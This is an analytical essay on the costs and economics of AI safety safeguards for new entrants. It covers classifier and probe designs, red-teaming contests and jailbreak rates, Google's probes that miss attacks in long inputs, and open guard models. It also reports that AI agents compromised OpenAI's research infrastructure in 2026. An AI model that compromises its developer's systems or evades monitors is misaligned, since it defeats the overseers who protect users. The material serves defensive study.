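Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which checks each answer together with the request. Attackers had learned to exploit the old output classifier because it checked answers without the request. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses in the new system less than half as often per attempt, but the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older pair.

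Next they put a cheaper classifier in front of the expensive one. The cheap classifier reads all traffic and passes on about 10%. It never refuses a request itself, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. Together with newer models and better engineering, this reduced the cost by a factor of 5.4.

Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to score harmfulness. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The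 probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the average is more accurate than either score alone. This step reduced the computation by another factor of eight.

The paper gives these costs relative to the older system. The overhead on the model itself follows from them:

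23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.9%

Here 1.5 is the exchange classifier's higher compute use, and 40 is the total reduction from that level. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The close match is probably partly luck, because the baseline in the 2026 paper was a rebuilt version of the older system that used somewhat different models, and the percentage also depends on how much compute the guarded model uses.

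On a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, less than the 87% Anthropic reports. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the old rate of 0.38%, but the rebuilt older system refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Both intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

Only part of the saving came from the two-stage design, which anyone can copy. A newer classifier model and the engineering improvements that came with it cut the cost to a third on their own, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the design. The newer model and much of the software belong to Anthropic, so a newcomer would have to get its own threefold saving from whatever small models it can find.

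A new frontier laboratory and anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get the factor of eight from the probe, because they can read the model's activations. A firm that rents another company's model usually can't read them, so it has to rely on the provider to run the probe.

### What can be bought, and what needs users

Anthropic built its 2026 classifiers from Claude Haiku models and from an unreleased model about a third as large. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers resisted attacks better when they were larger or had more training data, so the quality of the starting model matters. A newcomer could use small open-weight models instead, but may have to accept a somewhat weaker or slower classifier.

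Synthetic data is probably the part of the method that helps entrants most. *Human or Synthetic? (2026)*, a study of what a fixed budget buys for training models, priced 10,000 samples of human data at about $13,000 and found synthetic samples cheaper by orders of magnitude. To write synthetic examples of harmful answers, a developer needs a capable model that doesn't refuse. A laboratory that trains its own model can keep a copy from before safety training. A firm that only rents models would have more trouble, since the provider has trained them to refuse these requests.

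Anthropic relied less than one might expect on its users' conversations, which seem like an asset that only an incumbent has. For the harmless examples in the first version, it used data from contractors, not users. Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds using two public datasets, including WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. Cunningham and colleagues set the classifiers in their first three systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Those systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of Anthropic's real traffic, so the public data gave a usable and slightly cautious estimate of the refusal rate.

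Anthropic used real traffic mainly at the end, when it ran the final system silently on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026, and recorded what it would have refused. An entrant doesn't need Anthropic's volume for this. The entrant in the worked example, with 100 million requests a year, gets about 274,000 a day. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, that is nearly 140 refusals a day, enough for a reasonable estimate of the rate within a week. Firms that haven't launched yet lack such traffic, as do open-weight developers, whose users' requests go to other people's machines.

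Public data is a worse substitute for a firm's own traffic when the firm's customers are unusual. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and the 2026 probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A start-up that sells an assistant to chemists could calibrate on WildChat and then find that the assistant refuses harmless questions from its customers.

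| What the method needs | What Anthropic used | Where a newcomer could get it |
|---|---|---|
| A small model to train as a classifier | Claude Haiku and a smaller unreleased model | Public: small open-weight models |
| Harmful and harmless examples | Synthetic data, plus contractors' data in the first version | Bought: computation and contractors |
| Data for setting thresholds | WildChat and another public dataset | Public: the same datasets |
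| The refusal rate in practice | A month of its own traffic | Users, though a modest number is enough |
| Red-teaming | Prize contests and outside testers | Bought, at a price that depends on reputation |
| Engineers | A large in-house team | Bought, but slowly |

The engineering work is easy to underestimate. The 2026 paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and credits 14 of them with work on infrastructure for the probes and classifiers. This infrastructure directly affects safety. During the first contest, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that even a perfect classifier is useless if the software around it fails, and they recommend testing the whole system from end to end. Although this advice is free,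 a company still has to pay people to do the testing.

### The price of red-teaming

Red-teaming is the hardest item on the list to replace. For the prototype, Anthropic ran a contest through HackerOne, which organizes rewards for finding security flaws. The contest received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week. About 14,000 people tried it, and the 339 who got past the first question spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four people passed every level and shared $55,000, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

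These rates are low for skilled work because contestants earn money mainly if they succeed. Many presumably also want to be known for breaking Claude. A little-known company would attract fewer of them and might have to pay by the hour. At $100 an hour, an assumed rate for specialists, 4,720 hours would cost $472,000. Besides prizes, a company running a contest also pays for the model's computation, the organizer's fees and the staff who grade the reports.

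The second round of contests was larger. Cunningham and colleagues count a weakness as serious if an attack using it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Red-teaming queries | Serious weaknesses found | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt older system | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
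| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The final system's contest took an estimated 1,736 hours, and the top prize had risen to $35,000. Anthropic also had help that money doesn't easily buy from government institutes in Britain and the United States and the nonprofit FAR.AI, which attacked various versions. Contestants submitted 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak that matched an unguarded model's detail on every question. Expert attackers outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but needed great effort and automated tools.

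Even this much testing leaves some doubt about how good the final system is. If contestants had found weaknesses in it at the older system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 queries. The chance of finding one or none would still have been about 12%, assuming that each query has the same small chance of success. The results don't show whether the final system is better than the two intermediate ones. A newcomer would have much more doubt. With 20,000 queries, it would have about a 69% chance of finding no serious weakness even in the older system, so it could be unable to tell whether its own classifier is excellent or mediocre.

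This affects how much each company gains from lower computing costs. If the 50 cents per thousand requests in the worked example paid for the first version of the classifiers, reducing the overhead from 23.7% to 0.9% would save about 48 cents. That is $4.8 million a year for the incumbent and $48,000 for the entrant. A contest with $95,000 in prizes costs both companies the same. The entrant is still better off, because it would have needed a contest for the older version too, but most of what it now spends on the classifiers is a fixed cost.

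### Google's probes for Gemini

By January 2026, Google DeepMind had built on Anthropic's published work, as Teece's theory would predict, because Google already had almost everything else the method needs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings shaped the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The probes in the paper needed only 3,175 training examples and fairly small machines. But cybersecurity experts had labeled the real attacks, and some of the harmless examples came from traffic on Google's own services.

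The published methods did not work well enough unchanged. Gemini accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens, and the researchers wanted probes trained on short inputs to catch attacks in very long ones. An ordinary linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs. An attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most heavily, missed 88%. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier proposed taking a moving average of a linear probe's scores and using its highest value. That method missed under 2% of the attacks but flagged nearly 14% of harmless long requests.

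Training an attention probe on long inputs cut its miss rate to 1.3%, but the training cost 22 times as much. The researchers then designed new probes that needed only short training examples. The one they selected missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged about 1% of harmless long requests. In a two-stage system, it passed about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized language model. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, and every method tested still missed some known jailbreaks. The researchers say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defense.

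This is an example of absorptive capacity. Google had people who could find out why a published method failed on Gemini's inputs and design a better one. A newcomer without such people might have copied the moving average and only later tried to work out why it was turning away customers with long documents. But Google has since published its designs, so the next developer can skip that research.

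The two laboratories also give different practical advice. Anthropic recommends recomputing activations during training, because storing them creates a bottleneck, while Google recommends storing them on disk. The advice differs because Anthropic's probes read every layer of the model and Google's read only one, which produces far less data. A reader with some experience would work this out quickly, and Google explains it in its paper. Both papers are specific about design choices and settings, which makes the knowledge easier to absorb than Cohen and Levinthal's theory might suggest.

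Google's research tools also gave it a modest advantage. It tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. The winning design performed statistically indistinguishably from the best human-made designs. When the researchers repeated their tests on an open model, Gemma-2 9B, with 12 public datasets, the winning design did about as well as a plain attention probe. Google published an outline of the winning program, but not the improved prompts it had developed for attacking its own classifiers.

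Some of the expertise came from frontier models that a newcomer can also rent. The researchers got the core of the paper's method for deciding which requests the larger model should check from Gemini 3.0 Pro Deep Think and other frontier models, then verified and edited it. When Cohen and Levinthal wrote, outside expertise meant employees and consultants, who needed time to learn how a firm worked. If a model can read a new laboratory's code and a published paper together, a firm may now be able to buy part of what they thought it could not, though someone there must still be able to check the result.

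### Small teams and open models

Smaller projects have copied much of the inexpensive part of the published method. *HaloGuard 1.0 (2026)* is an open-weight constitutional classifier, and its 0.8-billion-parameter version started from a public Qwen3.5 model. Its developers trained it on 1,227,290 examples. At $1.30 each, that many human samples would have cost about $1.6 million, so a small team could hardly have afforded the project without synthetic data. Like Anthropic, they suggest running a small classifier on every request and sending doubtful cases to a larger model.

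The equipment can be very modest. *Fence (2026)* trained guard models on a Tesla T4, an old and inexpensive graphics chip, using synthetic data and two small public models, one of them Google's Gemma-3-1B. It compared the results with GPT-5.2. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM? (2025)* studies classifiers that can run on ordinary processors, alone or in several stages. It compares them with small open models trained on the same jailbreaks and estimates running costs from Amazon's standard cloud prices.

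These projects show that a small team can build this kind of classifier, but it is harder to show that the classifier withstands determined attackers. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* includes a fairly demanding automated test, which uses attacks from sources absent from the classifiers' training data. But those attacks are fixed in advance, whereas a person can study a refusal and try something else. Cunningham and colleagues, who presented their system in 2026, warn that relying only on synthetic tests can produce a defense that fits those tests too closely.

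Small developers could share some of this expense. Anthropic's researchers think a system's security depends more on the strength of its classifier than on the underlying model. If so, when one group pays people to attack an open classifier, every firm that uses that classifier gets some of the benefit. Probes are less suitable for sharing because each one works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. A developer that switches to a new model has to train and test a new probe.

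## Experience and learning curves

A company that has trained and tested safety probes for five models will probably do so faster for the sixth. Economists call this learning by doing. It could favor incumbents even when every method is public, because they have handled more attacks and released more models than newcomers, who can't get that experience from published methods.

### How cost falls with experience

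In the standard model of a learning curve, the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units made so far doubles:

c(n) = c(1) × n^(−b)

Here c(1) is the cost of the first unit, c(n) is the cost of the nth, and b is the steepness of the curve. If each doubling of n cuts the cost by 20%, b is 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright found in 1936 that the labor needed to build the Nth airframe fell as N^(−1/3), or about 21% per doubling.

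Suppose an incumbent has 100 times as much experience as an entrant. If unit cost falls 20% with each doubling of experience, the incumbent's unit cost is about 23% of the entrant's (100^(−0.32)), so the entrant pays 4.4 times as much per unit. This gap is large, but much smaller than the hundredfold difference in fixed cost per request in the earlier example. It also closes slowly, because the entrant needs almost nine times its present experience to halve its unit cost.

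This assumes that the entrant learns nothing from the incumbent. If 30% of the incumbent's 100 units of experience spills over, the entrant has 31 units, including 1 of its own, and pays only about 46% more than the incumbent.

| Share of the incumbent's experience that spills over | Entrant's effective experience (incumbent = 100) | Entrant's cost relative to the incumbent's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.4 times |
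| 10% | 11 | 2.0 times |
| 30% | 31 | 1.46 times |
| 50% | 51 | 1.24 times |

Even a small leak helps a lot, because a company that starts with almost no experience gains several doublings at once.

### What chipmakers learned from one another

The 30% figure comes from *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994), which studied quarterly shipments of memory chips by 32 companies between 1974 and 1992, over seven generations of chip. Early in a generation, a manufacturer may have to throw away as much as 90% of its output, but with practice that share can fall below 10%. On average, costs fell by about 20% each time cumulative production doubled. A company learned about 30% as much from a chip made by a rival as from one of its own. But a company's rivals together usually made more than three times as many chips as it did, so a typical company gained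 more experience from their production than from its own.

If AI safety worked the same way, an entrant would learn from every incumbent. With four incumbents of 100 units of experience each, the entrant would have 121 effective units and each incumbent about 190, and the entrant would pay only 16% more than an incumbent. That is probably too optimistic, because the four incumbents may well learn the same lessons separately.

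The 0.3 estimate is also less certain than it looks. Irwin and Klenow had no data on companies' production costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, using a model of how chipmakers compete. Their first method gave very imprecise estimates of spillovers, and they point out that the second may overstate them. They also couldn't tell how the knowledge spread. Companies may have paid for it by hiring one another's engineers or setting up joint ventures, in which case it wasn't free. It spread between countries as easily as within them, which is somewhat encouraging for AI developers far from San Francisco. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, also found significant spillovers in another type of memory chip, the EPROM, although companies learned mostly from their own production.

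### When experience keeps newcomers out

A newcomer with higher costs may still enter the market and accept losses while it learns. Kenneth Arrow brought learning by doing into the theory of economic growth in 1962, and Michael Spence showed in 1981 how it can protect the companies that start first. In Spence's model, the protection is greatest when learning is moderately fast, because slow learning gives the early companies little lead and very fast learning soon lets latecomers catch up.

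Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, model two companies that compete on price for one buyer after another. After each sale, the winner's later units cost less to make. Under some conditions, the further ahead a company is, the more likely it is to win the next sale, so its dominance reinforces itself. Cabral and Riordan also construct cases where the leader has no such advantage. When dominance reinforces itself, learning benefits society but leaves the companies worse off, presumably because they give up their profits by cutting prices to get ahead.

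Cabral and Riordan add to their model fixed costs that a company can avoid by leaving the market. The leader may then have a reason to price low enough to drive its rival out. Annual spending on safety is such a cost. An AI company that cuts its prices also gets more users, and with them more attacks to learn from, so the model fits the AI industry fairly well.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1983), in *Learning-by-Doing and Market Performance*, find that a small spillover of learning to rivals makes companies produce more if they ignore how their learning affects those rivals, but less if they take it into account. A laboratory that expects competitors to read its incident reports might also put less work into them, though it has other reasons to investigate, such as preventing a repeat of the incident.

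### What counts as experience in AI safety

All of these learning rates come from manufacturing. The 20% in the example is not an estimate for AI safety, where the true rate could be much higher or lower. To measure a learning curve for safety, researchers would have to hold the safety standard constant, as Canale proposes for the safety tax, and record how the cost of meeting it changes with experience. The falling cost of Anthropic's classifiers doesn't show such a curve, because newer models caused much of the fall.

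Researchers would also have to decide how to measure experience. If it means requests served, the incumbent in the worked example gains experience a hundred times as fast as the entrant. If it means models released, an incumbent with twenty releases has ten times the experience of an entrant with two. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of experience, the entrant then pays 2.1 times as much as the incumbent, instead of 4.4 times.

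Seeing more attacks doesn't necessarily teach a company more, because most attacks resemble earlier ones. According to Geanakoplos, Arrow concluded from theories of learning that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. Suppose an incumbent handles 10 billion requests a year and an entrant handles 100 million. An attack that turns up once in a million requests reaches the incumbent 10,000 times a year and the entrant 100 times, which is probably enough for the entrant to recognize it. An attack that turns up once in a billion requests reaches the incumbent ten times a year and the entrant about once a decade. The incumbent's extra traffic therefore helps most against rare attacks, if somebody notices them. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes chipmakers' learning to deliberate work on improving output and reducing costs,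 rather than to production volume itself. Similarly, an AI company may learn very little from billions of requests if nobody studies them.

Policies are easier to copy. A newcomer can read an incumbent's latest usage policy without having gone through the disputes that shaped it, although the newcomer may not understand why a particular exception is there.

Serious incidents are rare, and a company can learn a great deal from one. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, says the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with heavy restrictions. After what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models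 intended for release. It tested and strengthened its research environments, extended its monitoring, and began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

Some of that experience is now public. OpenAI has shared findings from the incident, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved. A newcomer can learn from both without having an incident of its own, but it doesn't have the staff who rebuilt the system.

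Large companies can also lose less while learning such lessons. On August 7, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of that drop. A new laboratory with only one model could not have shifted its computing power to others, and much of it might have stood idle.

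### When old experience stops helping

Experience can lose value when products change. Irwin and Klenow found that learning carried over from one generation of memory chip to the next in only two of seven generations, and the effect in those two was only marginally significant. Gruber found that learning carried over widely in EPROMs, another kind of memory chip. If two kinds of memory chip can differ this much, it is hard to guess how well experience with one AI model prepares a company for the next one.

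If nine tenths of the incumbent's 100 units of experience concern chatbots and are useless for agents that operate computers on their own, while the entrant's single unit is all about agents, the entrant's cost falls from 4.4 to 2.1 times the incumbent's. A new kind of attack could have the same effect. But incumbents tend to have the most capable models and the most users, so they will often be the first to encounter the new problem and start learning from it.

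Companies also lose experience over time. In a 2000 study of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, Lanier Benkard estimated that the company lost close to 40% of its accumulated experience each year. At that rate, a company that has worked steadily for ten years retains only about two and a half years' worth. A competitor that works at the same pace but started a year ago would pay about 34% more per unit, compared with 110% more if neither lost any experience. But this doesn't help an entrant much against a company with a hundred times its traffic, because the larger company replaces the experience it loses.

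*First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) lists several advantages that latecomers have. They can benefit from the pioneers' investments for free, and they enter after much of the uncertainty about technology and customers has been resolved. Abrupt changes in technology give them new opportunities to enter, and established companies are sometimes slow to adapt. A laboratory that builds its first safety classifier today can start from the two-stage design, so it pays for only one version of the system, while the pioneer paid for several.

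### AI systems as safety researchers

AI agents can now do some of the work of turning experience into better safeguards, which until recently required people. A company that trains the strongest models can use them for this work before it sells them. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research. If so, a company's lead in models could give it a lead in safety, even over a competitor with equally good staff and access to the same papers.

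OpenAI's use of agents grew quickly in 2026. In its September report, the company counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in its research organization. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026) report, from November, gives a median of $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 a day.

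These figures measure how much AI the researchers used, not how much they achieved. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

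The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Safety work includes both kinds of task. Watching for odd behavior during training resembles monitoring a run, while a classifier that has to stop an answer halfway through depends on the code that runs the finished model. According to OpenAI's September report, high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents produced, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

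The overall effect of all this on the speed of research is harder to establish. Staff surveys are an unreliable measure. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. METR had better evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, because Anthropic gave it access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. These estimates cover progress in capabilities, so safety research may have sped up by more or less.

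Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, argues that work other than coding limits how much research speeds up when coding gets faster, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. If half of a project is work that agents can't help with, even instant coding would at most double its speed. In safety projects, that half might include deciding what a model should refuse, or persuading outside experts to attack it. Agents might help more with compliance paperwork.

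Outsiders can rent many of these tools later. If an entrant's agents in October 2026 could do only what OpenAI's could do in March, they would complete 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks instead of 46%, and 13% of the longer ones instead of 35%. A seven-month delay would matter quite a lot, and more so the faster agents improved. This is only an illustration, because an agent's success also depends on the software and computing power supporting it, and an outsider may wait more or less than seven months for an equivalent model.

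However, an entrant whose own model is also seven months behind may not need the newest agents. It has to secure a model like the one the incumbent secured seven months ago, and it can rent agents about as good as those the incumbent had then. It can also read whatever the incumbent has published since. The delay hurts most if the entrant wants to compete at the frontier, because it then faces the newest safety problems with older tools.

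Price may be as much of an obstacle as delay. At $2,400 a day, agents for one researcher cost about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. For ten safety researchers, that is $6 million, more than half of the entrant's fixed safety budget in the worked example. OpenAI pays only for the computing power, although it could have sold that capacity to customers. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced ChatGPT models, and an entrant can benefit from any safety research they publish. However, the entrant still has to pay for agents to work on its own models.

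## What papers and open tools give to entrants

A new company can download a safety classifier that somebody else has trained, or rent a model whose provider already screens requests, instead of building its own classifier from Anthropic's or Google's papers. Each option removes a different part of the safety cost per request, F/q + v, where F is the fixed cost, q is the number of requests and v is the variable cost of each request.

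A paper removes the cost of discovering the method, but the entrant still pays v and the parts of F that cover engineers, data and testing. A free tool also removes most of the development work. The entrant still has to fit the tool to its product, test it there and pay for the computation, so F shrinks but v remains, and is sometimes higher than it would be with a custom-built classifier. A rented model with built-in safeguards turns most of F into a price per request, so the entrant's low traffic matters much less.

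Renting suits small firms but becomes less attractive as they grow. In the worked example, a firm that does all its own safety work pays $10 million a year plus 50 cents per thousand requests. Suppose a firm that rents spends $100,000 a year on its own safety work, and that safety adds $5 per thousand requests to the provider's price. At 100 million requests a year, renting costs $6 per thousand requests, while doing all the work in-house costs $100.50. Above 2.2 billion requests a year, doing the work in-house costs less.

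### A classifier that reads the policy

One of the most useful free tools is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), anyone can use, modify and deploy them under the Apache 2.0 license, a standard free software license that permits commercial use.

To build an ordinary safety classifier, a developer collects thousands of labeled examples of safe and unsafe content, and the classifier infers the policy from them. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the user supplies a written policy and the message to check. The model reasons about whether the message breaks the policy, then returns its verdict and reasoning. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and apply it without any labeled examples.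 OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding a model for agreeing with human experts.

The savings depend on how many policies a company has and how often they change. Suppose a conventional classifier needs 30,000 labeled samples at $1.30 each, the price of human data in the earlier comparison. The samples cost $39,000, which is 39 cents per thousand requests for the entrant and less than half a cent for the incumbent. A model that reasons about every message could easily cost more than 39 cents per thousand to run. But an entrant with ten policies that each need new samples twice a year would spend $780,000, or $7.80 per thousand requests, and would then have a good reason to use the free model.

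On OpenAI's own three tests, the free models were roughly as good as Safety Reasoner, the tool the company used internally. In the most demanding test, the models had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. Both sizes of the free model outperformed gpt-5-thinking, a much larger OpenAI model. On a moderation dataset that OpenAI had published in 2022, they slightly outperformed everything else tested, although their lead over Safety Reasoner was not statistically significant. On ToxicChat, a public collection of requests to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking and Safety Reasoner did marginally better than the free models.

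OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled samples can still outperform the models, especially on complex risks, and that the models can be too slow and expensive to run on everything. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of total computation for safety reasoning, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's latest Constitutional Classifiers. OpenAI reduces the expense with a two-stage design like Anthropic's, and sometimes by running the check in the background while the user reads the answer. An entrant can copy this arrangement, but it then needs a small first-stage classifier for each subject, and training one brings back some of the labeling cost.

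OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) reports that even experienced teams often struggle to turn a safety goal into precise rules, which takes knowledge of both the subject and AI. OpenAI therefore published six ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, covering risks such as dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay, with advice from outside groups including Common Sense Media. The six reflect OpenAI's experience but not all of its internal policies. An entrant can use them as a first draft of its teen safety rules but still has to write its own rules for other risks.

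### How the open classifiers compare

Developers now have many open classifiers to choose from. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, tested 18 of them, including models from Google, NVIDIA, OpenAI and the research institute Ai2. Several build on another company's open model. NVIDIA's classifier started from Meta's Llama 3.1, and Ai2's WildGuard from a Mistral model. *PGuard* (November 2026), which proposes a new classifier, still compared it with Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, among others.

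| Classifier | Developer | Parameters | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | Applies preset categories of harm |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Applies preset categories in many languages; one version checks answers as the model writes them |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 or 120 billion | Applies the user's own policy to text and explains its verdict |
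| Shieldstral | Mistral | 3 billion | Checks text and images |
| PolicyLM | Musubi | 1.7 billion | Scores content against the user's policy in a single pass |

These classifiers work much less well on AI agents than on chatbots. *SafePro* (2026) tested two of them on unsafe instructions to agents that do professional work. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, with a policy written for the test, detected 50.5% of the instructions, and Qwen3Guard detected 10.9%. In *StepGuard* (2026), classifiers judged whether an agent's entire run of a task was safe. Qwen3Guard averaged 54.7 out of 100 and Llama Guard 3, an older version, averaged 46.5, while the closed model GPT-5.4 scored 83.0. General-purpose open models also beat the specialized classifiers. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, scored 82.1, and even a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 70.5.

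A start-up that sells agents might therefore do better with a general open model than with a free classifier. This would save on development, but the largest open models would cost far more to run. *StepGuard* trains its own small classifier to judge each step an agent takes, in an attempt to avoid this trade-off.

Free software also reduces the cost of evaluation. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs tests on a model and scores the results. Anthropic's Petri uses one model to play a user and simulate the tools and environment of the model being tested, and another to grade the conversation. Inspect saves an entrant from writing its own testing software, and Petri also saves some of the work of inventing scenarios. The entrant still has to pay for computing and employ someone who can tell a serious result from a meaningless one.

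### ROOST and the users of free tools

The best evidence that the available open tools are being used comes from ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that launched in Paris in February 2025. *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord raised more than $27 million for it. François's *Launching ROOST* puts the initial funding at $28 million.

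ROOST maintains two main programs, Osprey and Coop. Osprey applies a platform's rules to events as they happen, to stop large-scale abuse. Coop is a console where people review doubtful cases, which ROOST developed from technology it bought with philanthropic money from a start-up, Cove. ROOST also distributes other developers' safety models, including gpt-oss-safeguard. It provided no content rules at its launch, and Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* noted that platforms would have to write their own. OpenAI's policies for teenagers, released through ROOST, now fill part of that gap.

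ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey. Osprey handles more than 50 million events a day, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo*. That is about 18 billion a year, nearly twice the traffic of the incumbent in the worked example, so the software can handle a large platform. These figures are weaker evidence that small companies benefit, because Discord is a large company and one of ROOST's founders.

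In ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, one unnamed adopter with tens of millions of users estimates that its annual spending on safety tools fell by about 95% after it began running its own copy of Coop. If the entrant in the worked example spent $1 million a year on such tools, the same reduction would save $9.50 per thousand requests. The estimate doesn't cover the people who review cases, who may well cost more than the software. Kyodo, a messaging platform with a small team, credits Coop with catching threats it had previously missed. ROOST selected these testimonials, and both come from online platforms. They suggest that a firm building a chat product on someone else's model could save a lot, but a new frontier laboratory has other, larger safety costs.

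Smaller AI companies also contribute tools. Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, explains that Mistral, a French AI laboratory, built its classifier to screen the data used to fine-tune its models and to moderate the inputs and outputs of the models in its product Vibe. Mistral built it even though gpt-oss-safeguard was already free. One reason may be that Mistral needed to check images, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes models that handle only text. A laboratory with unusual needs may still have to develop its own tool when a free one exists, but Mistral released its classifier for free, so other laboratories with the same needs don't have to build one.

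The newer tools are also cheaper to run than gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI gave away, and much smaller companies produced them in roughly a year. Zentropi, another contributor, released a classifier that reads the user's policy and, according to ROOST, is fast and cheap enough to run at scale. Musubi's PolicyLM returns a score for each category of harm in one pass, whereas reasoning models may write hundreds of tokens for every decision.

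### How a new laboratory used the published work

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, is an example of a well-funded new laboratory using published methods. It released its first model, Inkling, with open weights in July 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits Anthropic, the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute for work on data filtering, and OpenAI for a way of testing what happens when someone fine-tunes a model to misbehave.

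The company ran its own tests on dangerous knowledge, on general misuse and on harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. It also gave four outside organizations early access. Scale AI looked for violations of the model's rules, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. A new laboratory can evidently get specialist testing without building a team for each subject.

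Thinking Machines then trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and tested them, because users could train the model the same way. It concluded that neither the released models nor the altered ones were likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The results were similar to those of other open models, so they don't show that the entrant matched an incumbent's closed service. The standard also compares each release only with the models already available, so total risk can rise a lot over many releases even if each adds a little.

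### Why the kind of technique matters

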